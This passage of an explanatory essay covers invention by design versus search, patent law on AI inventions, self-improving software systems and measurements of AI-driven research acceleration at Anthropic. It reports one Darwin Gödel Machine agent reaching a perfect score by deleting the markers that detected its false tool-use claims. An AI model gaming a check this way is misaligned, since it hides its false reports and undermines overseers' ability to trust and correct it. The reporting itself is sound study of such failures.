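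Engineers have had great success with single networks trained on a whole task, and Tesla's driving software has moved in the same direction. This weakens Bradshaw and Lienert's earlier suggestion that inventors of complex AI systems, such as speech recognisers, would do better to identify the necessary functions, then build and test a module for each. Dividing a problem by function was a much better method than building and flying whole gliders, but it isn't always better than gradient descent.

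Bradshaw's argument is stronger when applied to the people who build AI systems. He imagines a researcher who adds a new technique for handling noisy data and finds that the system now beats a rival by 2%. The technique might have improved the system by 25% while its other parts made it 23% worse, in which case the researcher should move the technique to a better system. The overall score can't show this. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed to try to separate such effects.

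### Variation and selection without a designer

The main rival to the design view is the idea that variation and selection can produce good designs that nobody understands. Evolution produced birds' wings without any knowledge of aerodynamics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". One of his examples was termites, which build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound.

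The historian George Basalla applied a similar idea to technology. According to Bradshaw, Basalla argued that some inventions arise when inventors make random changes to existing objects and society keeps the ones it likes. The paper clip is an example, since inventors patented many different shapes soon after suitable wire became available.

Bradshaw replies that the changes were not random. Bending wire at random would usually produce a three-dimensional tangle, but the patented clips were all fairly flat and had loops that could grip paper. He also doubts that random changes could have produced a television or a telephone in a reasonable time, because so many parts have to work together. These are good objections to blind variation by people, but they are weaker against evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years, or against a computer that can test millions of candidates.

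The computer scientist John Koza tried this with programs. His method, genetic programming, repeatedly varies and scores programs as AlphaEvolve does, but it alters and recombines the best ones by fixed rules instead of using a language model to edit them. Koza's group evolved electrical circuits this way, and some matched circuits that people had already patented. This strongly supports the rival view, because a process with no theory of electronics produced designs that patent offices had accepted as inventions.

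#### How much the person who sets up the search contributes

In *Clarifying Assumptions About Artificial Intelligence Before Revolutionising Patent Law* (2022), Kim, Alber and colleagues argued that such results owe more to people than they seem to. Before genetic programming can begin, someone has to choose the building blocks, the scoring formula, the settings and the rule for stopping. Koza and his colleagues had proposed a ratio of what the computer adds to the intelligence the person supplies. Kim and colleagues think dividing the credit is pointless because the person's preparation determines the outcome.

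They are right that writing a good scoring formula can take great skill. But a problem can have a definite answer that no one has found yet. In Kim and colleagues' example of a problem for a computer, 4*x* = 16, the equation determines that *x* is 4, but someone or something still has to solve it. Similarly, the rules of matrix multiplication determine which formulas are correct, but AlphaEvolve still had to find its 48 products.

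The same equation helps explain what a search does and doesn't find. One way to solve it is to start at *x* = 0 and repeatedly change *x* to reduce the penalty (4*x* − 16)². With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent moves to 1.28, then 2.15, then 2.74, and keeps getting closer to 4. A person who divides both sides by 4 gets the answer immediately and can explain why the same method works for 5*x* = 20. The gradient search returns only a number. A search through programs could return "divide the right side by the number in front of *x*", which is a method, even if the search involved no understanding of division.

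A blind search can produce a method that people can explain afterward. Design can also involve much trial and error, as the Wrights' wind-tunnel tests did. Bradshaw and Lienert themselves say that searching by function often involves a smaller search through designs. The design view therefore better explains what makes an invention intelligible and easy to adapt than how every invention comes about.

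### What patent law requires

Patent offices have to decide what counts as an invention and who made it, so their decisions are a useful test of whether the design view matches how people treat inventions in practice. But because patent law is about who gets rights, those decisions don't settle what a network computes.

#### Having the idea

US law appears at first to adopt the design view. Burk (2021), in *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine*, explains that the core of inventing is "conception", which means having a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Building the invention afterwards is called reduction to practice, and it requires no inventive skill.

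However, patent law also recognises accidental inventions. Burk's main example is the hybridoma, a cell made by fusing an antibody-producing cell with a cancer cell, which keeps growing and secretes a single kind of antibody. Researchers can't predict which antibody a fusion will produce, and may make hundreds before they get a useful one. In such cases, conception occurs when a person recognises what the cell has produced. The inventor doesn't need to have planned the molecule or worked out a method for producing it.

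Burk applies the same rule to machine learning. If a system produces a useful molecule, the person who recognises its nature and use is the inventor. The system can't be the inventor because it has no mind in which conception could occur. By the time he wrote, the European, British and US patent offices had all rejected applications that named an AI system as the inventor.

This legal position is coherent, but we can learn little about the system from it. Burk describes machine learning as rapidly generating and testing statistical models until one fits the data well enough. This description suits searches like AlphaEvolve's better than training by gradient descent. A hybridoma would not be an inventor however well we understood its chemistry, so comparing a network to one doesn't help us decide whether the network has learned an algorithm.

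Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at what people do. They would credit the invention to whoever decides how to apply machine learning to a particular technical problem, not to whoever developed a general-purpose technique such as backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients. They argue this partly on the grounds that people could not realistically tell a computer what to do without telling it how, at least in the foreseeable future. Language models have weakened that claim by writing programs for the Tower of Hanoi and for an unfamiliar maze game. People still chose those tasks, but they specified much less of the solution than Kim and colleagues expected.

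They also object to calling learned correlations "rules" while the causes behind them remain hidden. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which learned from about 170,000 known structures. It predicts the final shape but not how the protein folds into it. That is a fair criticism of headlines claiming that AlphaFold had solved protein folding. But a system can follow a definite procedure without modelling causes, as Kepler's method of predicting orbits shows.

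#### Describing the invention

To get a patent, an inventor has to disclose enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. This is less than the design view requires, because the disclosure doesn't have to explain why the invention works.

Patent law relaxed the disclosure requirement further for biotechnology. Inventors couldn't always describe a unique cell line well enough for others to reproduce it, so the law allowed them to put a sample in a public repository instead. Burk suggests doing the same with AI systems that nobody can adequately describe. The inventor would deposit a working copy, and perhaps the training data too. An inventor could also define such a system in the patent by the process that produced it. A network could then meet the disclosure requirement even if its learned method remained unknown.

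A patent also requires that the invention wasn't obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Some commentators worry that powerful search tools will make everything obvious. Burk answers that the test is whether such a person would have found the particular solution in the patent, not just some solution. Kim and colleagues add that the European Patent Office can treat the skilled person as a team, which could include a machine learning expert. Any result that team would have reached by routine methods would then be obvious. In both accounts, obviousness depends on whether the result was within ordinary reach, regardless of whether the inventor can explain it.

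#### *Recentive v. Fox*

An American case from April 2025 comes closer to the design view. *Driving the Machine Learning Engine is not Enough* (Landman, Pattengale and colleagues, 2025) describes how Recentive Analytics sued Fox over four patents on using machine learning to schedule events and to update network maps, which match television stations with programmes. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that handles patent cases, ruled that the patents were not eligible for protection.

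The court first asked whether the patents were directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea, and then whether they added an inventive concept. It accepted that Recentive's methods found useful patterns that people had missed. But it concluded that the patents claimed only the abstract idea of applying generic machine learning to a conventional problem, and that using it in a new field added nothing inventive. The patents didn't describe any specific improvement to machine learning or explain how to achieve one.

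Recentive had a goal and a general-purpose tool, but the court wanted a more specific method. So Landman and colleagues advise applicants to describe technical details, such as how they select training data or optimise a model's parameters, instead of the results they hope for.

Those details describe how people built and trained the system. The ruling against Recentive's patents didn't depend on whether its trained models had learned an exact scheduling algorithm or a collection of shortcuts.

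## Software that improves itself

Recentive lost its case partly because its patents described no specific improvement to machine learning. Several research systems now search for such improvements automatically, and some use what they find to change themselves. Self-improving software changes its own code, weights or training procedure, and performs better as a result.

Suppose a spam filter keeps missing scams that hide behind shortened links. One option is to train the network on more of these scams, which changes its weights. Another is to rewrite the program around the network, for example by adding a step that expands every link before the network processes the message. The weights stay the same, and anyone can read the new step and copy it into another filter. The last option is to find a better training procedure, such as a new rule for adjusting weights. The filter then needs retraining,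 but the rule might also work for networks unrelated to email.

On the design view, the important difference between these results is that people can understand the link-expanding step and build on it, whereas the new weights may only fit the data better. But some of the systems below have produced improvements that are only readable or only reusable.

Software most commonly improves itself through further training. A language model writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the correct solutions more likely. Huang, Wen and colleagues similarly trained a small transformer on its own answers to longer and longer problems. The learned method may improve, but nobody can see how by reading the weights. Other people can copy the weights and train them further, but they usually can't transfer a change from one network to another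 with a different design.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the most demanding version of self-rewriting software in 2003. His Gödel machine spends part of its time on its task and part of it searching for proofs about itself. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware, what it knows about its surroundings and the goal it has to maximise.
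2. It searches for a change to its code, together with a proof that making the change now will do more for the goal than continuing to search.
3. If it finds such a proof, it makes the change. The change can affect any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

Every rewrite therefore comes with a reason why it helps, at least in the sense of a proof that a computer can check. But people can rarely prove that a change to real software is worth making. Nobody can prove that a new prompt will help a language model fix more bugs, for example, because that depends on which bugs turn up. The machine would not make any improvement that it couldn't prove, however large. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version wasn't feasible until capable language models arrived, and the later systems dropped the requirement for proof.

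### Evolving a learning procedure from nothing

AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020, searched for training procedures. It began with empty programs with three parts: one to set up memory, one to predict an answer and one to learn from the right answer. The system made random changes, such as inserting an instruction or altering a number, and kept the programs that learned best on small test tasks. The instructions were basic mathematical operations, and none was a ready-made learning method.

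On simple tasks, the search found gradient descent, and then small neural networks trained by it. On a simplified image task, its best program reached about 84% accuracy, compared with about 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network. After some tidying, the researchers could read the program and recognised several techniques that people already used, including adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time.

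So a blind search can find a learning algorithm that people can understand, although the researchers gave it a large hint by dividing the program into three parts. But AutoML-Zero didn't improve itself, because the procedures it found played no part in its search, which used the same kinds of random changes throughout.

### Language models that write the improvements

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023, is a partial example of software that improves itself. It starts with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver uses a language model to write several revised versions and returns the best one. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to revise and scored each revised improver by how well it did on other tasks.

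The language model suggested search methods that are standard in computer science, such as keeping several promising versions at once or combining parts of the best ones. One of the test tasks was learning a parity function from noisy data, the problem that learners restricted to averages fail on. With GPT-4 the improvers got better over several rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse. The model's weights never changed, so the quality of its suggestions limited how much improvement was possible.

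In *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024) object that such systems often rely on a stronger outside model and never train the model that proposes improvements on its successes. Their alternative, Self-Developing, does train that model.

The improvements are methods for merging networks. Suppose several networks started out with the same weights and then had further training on different subjects. Subtracting the original weights from each network's weights shows what the further training changed. A merging method combines these changes and adds the result to the weights of one model, here called the seed. Self-Developing searches for merging methods in three rounds:

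1. A copy of the seed model, which the researchers call the algorithm factory, writes 3,000 merging methods as Python functions. Usually only 100 to 300 of them run.
2. The system applies each working method to the seed model and tests the merged model on mathematics problems.
3. It trains the factory to prefer methods like the top 3% over methods like the bottom 10%.
4. The retrained factory writes the next 3,000 methods.

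The seed was an open model with about 7 billion weights. The table gives the test scores of the best merged model from each round. GSM8k is the set of school word problems that *GSM-Symbolic* altered, and MATH contains harder problems.

| | GSM8k | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 70.1% | 0.5% |
| Round 1 | 75.8% | 7.0% |
| Round 2 | 76.0% | 7.5% |
| Round 3 | 76.1% | 8.5% |

The best merging method designed by people scored 71.9% on GSM8k and 8.5% on MATH, so the machine-written methods clearly beat it on GSM8k but only matched it on MATH. Nearly all the gain on GSM8k came in the first round. The difference between the first and third rounds is about four of the test's 1,220 questions, which could easily be chance. Training the factory raised the proportion of good methods it wrote but hardly improved the best method's score on GSM8k.

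The loop is also incomplete, because Ishibashi and colleagues applied every method to the original seed model rather than to the improved model from the previous round.

#### Readable code that nobody has explained

The methods are ordinary code, and they also worked on networks that were not used in the search. The best method merged three new networks into one that scored 78.8% on GSM8k, compared with 71.4% for the best human-designed method. That margin makes the method look a little better than it is, because one of the new networks scored 75.5% by itself.

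People can therefore read and reuse these methods, but it's less clear that anyone understands them. One method from the first round merges two changes, *x* and *y*, as 0.33*x* + 0.33*y* + 0.33 max(*x*, *y*) + 0.01 min(*x*, *y*). If two networks raised the same weight by 0.2 and 0.6, the merged change is an increase of 0.464, which is larger than the average of 0.4. If they lowered it by 0.2 and 0.6, the merged change is a decrease of 0.336, which is smaller than the average. The formula favours increases over decreases, and there is no obvious reason that should help with mathematics.

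A method from the third round barely adapts to how similar the networks are, although it is described as doing so. It uses a distance meant to combine size and direction, but the code first scales both sets of changes to length 1. The distance then reduces to a constant plus a tenth of the gap between them, so each adaptive factor can vary by less than 5%. The method may still work well for other reasons. Anyone with the code can find the mismatch between description and code with a few lines of algebra, which would be impossible if the method were hidden in a network's weights.

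### Replacing the proof with a test

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of software that rewrites itself but uses a test instead of a proof. The software is a coding agent, which is a language model together with a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The process has four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only one.
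2. The parent looks at tasks it failed and edits its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent can still edit code, and discards it if not.

The archive keeps agents that aren't currently the best, because a mediocre agent may lead to a much better one. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in open-source software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

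The language model inside the agents stayed the same. The agents improved the code around it, for example by adding better tools for editing files and a step that generates several solutions and chooses among them. These changes are designs in the ordinary sense, since an engineer can see what each is for. The changes also helped when the researchers put a different language model into the agent.

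A test is weaker than a proof, however, because an agent can pass it without doing what the researchers wanted. In one experiment, the researchers asked for an agent that would stop claiming to have used tools it hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers' program used to detect these false claims. The researchers could work out what had happened because the change was in readable code.

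The system also could not change the human-written code that chooses parents and manages the archive, so it could improve its coding but not its way of searching.

Later systems have relaxed this restriction or changed how the search works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure it uses to make edits, and reports that its gains carry over between fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. An agent that solves 30% of tasks but has descendants that solve 50% can rank above an agent that solves 35% and whose descendants do no better. The same survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while it works on a task.

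### A learning rule that nobody can read

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a machine-discovered training procedure for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. People normally write the rule that turns rewards into changes to the program's weights, but DeepMind's researchers replaced it with a second neural network.

A group of learning programs played Atari video games. After each stretch of play, a second network received their predictions, actions and rewards, and produced new targets for their predictions and actions. Gradient descent then adjusted the second network so that programs trained on its targets earned more reward later. The resulting learning rule did better than human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and it also performed well on games that weren't used to discover it. A version discovered on 103 games and other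 tasks did even better on new ones.

This procedure is a set of weights rather than a few lines of mathematics like AutoML-Zero's, which makes it the clearest case of a result that people can reuse but not read. The researchers analysed some of what it had learned and found that it predicted important events before they happened, but they couldn't write the rule down. It is still a training procedure, and it works on tasks it wasn't fitted to, so calling it only a better fit seems too harsh.

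### AlphaEvolve and its maker's own models

AlphaEvolve has also helped train the Gemini models that propose its edits. Large matrix multiplications run faster if the software splits them into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing these blocks, which made one of the matrix multiplication routines used to train Gemini 23% faster on average. Novikov and colleagues report that this reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

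The two figures differ so much because this code accounts for only a small part of training time. Making it 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%. If that saves 1% of total training time, the code originally took up about 5% of the total, which is the most that speeding it up could save.

A language model helped speed up the training of its successors by producing a readable rule that engineers could check. Faster training doesn't by itself make a model more capable, but Google could use the saved time to train the next model slightly longer, which might make AlphaEvolve slightly better at finding further savings. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains from this feedback loop as moderate and say each cycle takes months.

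### When gains compound

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which each cycle's improvements increase the capacity for further improvement. People, AI agents and testing software can carry out this process together, without a single AI rewriting itself. The system as a whole must become better at research, so it isn't enough for AI to do more of the work or for one component to improve.

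A feedback loop can also exist without leading to runaway growth. Suppose the first round of improvement makes a system 10% better, and each later round yields a fixed multiple of the gain before it. For simplicity, the table adds up the gains as percentages of the original performance:

| Total gain after | Each gain half the last | Each gain equal to the last | Each gain 1.1 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
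| 1 round | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| 3 rounds | 17.5% | 30% | 33% |
| 10 rounds | 19.98% | 100% | 159% |

If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total approaches 20%, however many rounds follow. Progress is steady if the gains stay the same size, and it accelerates only if each gain is larger than the one before.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same idea to AI research. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Whether the loop accelerates or fades out depends on the product of its elasticities. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 10%, and a 10% rise in research output improves AI by 5%. The elasticities are 1 and 0.5, so the product is 0.5 and the loop fades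 out like the one in the table's first column. If the same improvement in AI raised research output by 22% instead, the product would be 1.1 and the loop would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that current feedback loops aren't strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. An AI system might become very good at the benchmarks AI researchers use without becoming equally good at other valuable work.

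Most published systems seem to improve less with each round. Self-Developing gained 5.7 percentage points on GSM8k, then 0.2, then 0.1. This isn't conclusive, because the system could change only how it merged networks. A company that can change every part of how it builds its models has many more possible improvements to try.

### Measurements inside Anthropic

The best data on that kind of loop come from Anthropic, which has published several measurements of how much its Claude models contribute to building their successors.

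In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

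Another of Anthropic's tests resembles the search for better training code. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend heavily on how slow the starting program was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52.

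Claude also ran a research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic writes that in engineering, "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method". Choosing goals and directions remains harder for Claude. In 129 research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion for the next step 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the person's choice had been good, the judge preferred models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

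In September, Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky.

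#### From shares of work to speed

The share of work that AI does doesn't measure how fast research moves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the same document as estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Newer and more independent evidence suggests a higher figure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did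 before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's broader range for the true speed-up is 1.3 to 3.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR also considered explanations such as a hiring spree or a research breakthrough, which might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

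The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in a few weeks doesn't necessarily mean that research sped up during those weeks. Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7 between the two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could still argue that the pace didn't change apart from a single jump with Mythos.

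The benchmark index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this difference between narrow and broad capabilities. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. But even if 12 were accurate, it would be consistent with an overall figure of 1.9. If 52% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't speed up, the whole would go 1.9 times as fast.

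Human supervision hasn't sped up. Anthropic found that reviewing code had become a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. A later company study, reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

#### Whether the doubling has happened

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The company said in its August risk report that its models hadn't reached that threshold. METR disagreed in part. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

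Anthropic then changed its position in a filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The September finding of no sustained doubling therefore no longer reflects Anthropic's overall view, but the company still hasn't claimed that a released model has doubled its pace.

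A doubling of research speed also wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. Research could stay at twice its old speed, as it would if AI tools stopped improving. The acceleration sustains itself only if each generation of models speeds up research enough to produce a larger gain in the next. METR reports that AI's contribution is growing and that it saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that forecast. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loops are strengthening, but the two sources aren't fully independent because Cunningham works at METR.

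Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

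### Whether compounding requires understanding

The design view suggests a stronger claim about these loops, that improvements build on one another only if they are designs that somebody understands. A good argument for this is that an overall score doesn't show which parts of a system are worth keeping and building on, as in Bradshaw's example of the 2% improvement. Small, unexplained gains may also interfere with each other when engineers combine them.

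DeepMind's learning rule counts against the strict version of the claim, because it trains other programs on new games even though nobody can write the rule down. For the gains to compound, those programs would have to help find the next rule, but they only play games. So the rule shows that an opaque improvement can be reused, but not that a loop made entirely of such improvements would keep going.

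Anthropic's data are better evidence about whether models can help build their successors. Nobody can explain most of what happens inside Claude, yet it seems to speed up work on later models. If METR's estimate is roughly right, a model can contribute to the next one even if people don't understand the methods it has learned.

However, Claude mostly contributes code and experimental results, which people can read, test and correct. Anthropic counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it. By that standard, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. So although nobody fully understands the models in Anthropic's loop, people can understand what the models produce, and the evidence doesn't show how well the loop would work if they couldn't.

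Understanding the code also slows the loop, because people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Reducing human review would probably make the loop faster in the short run, but it would also make it easier for an agent to succeed by disabling the check, as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did. Anthropic also warns that faults in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

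The company's reason for removing so much from METR's report is a small clue to the form its own gains take. It said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of that information may simply reveal which directions are worth trying. But rivals can't see or copy Claude's weights, so the information would help them only if at least some of the gains came from ideas or methods that also work on other models.
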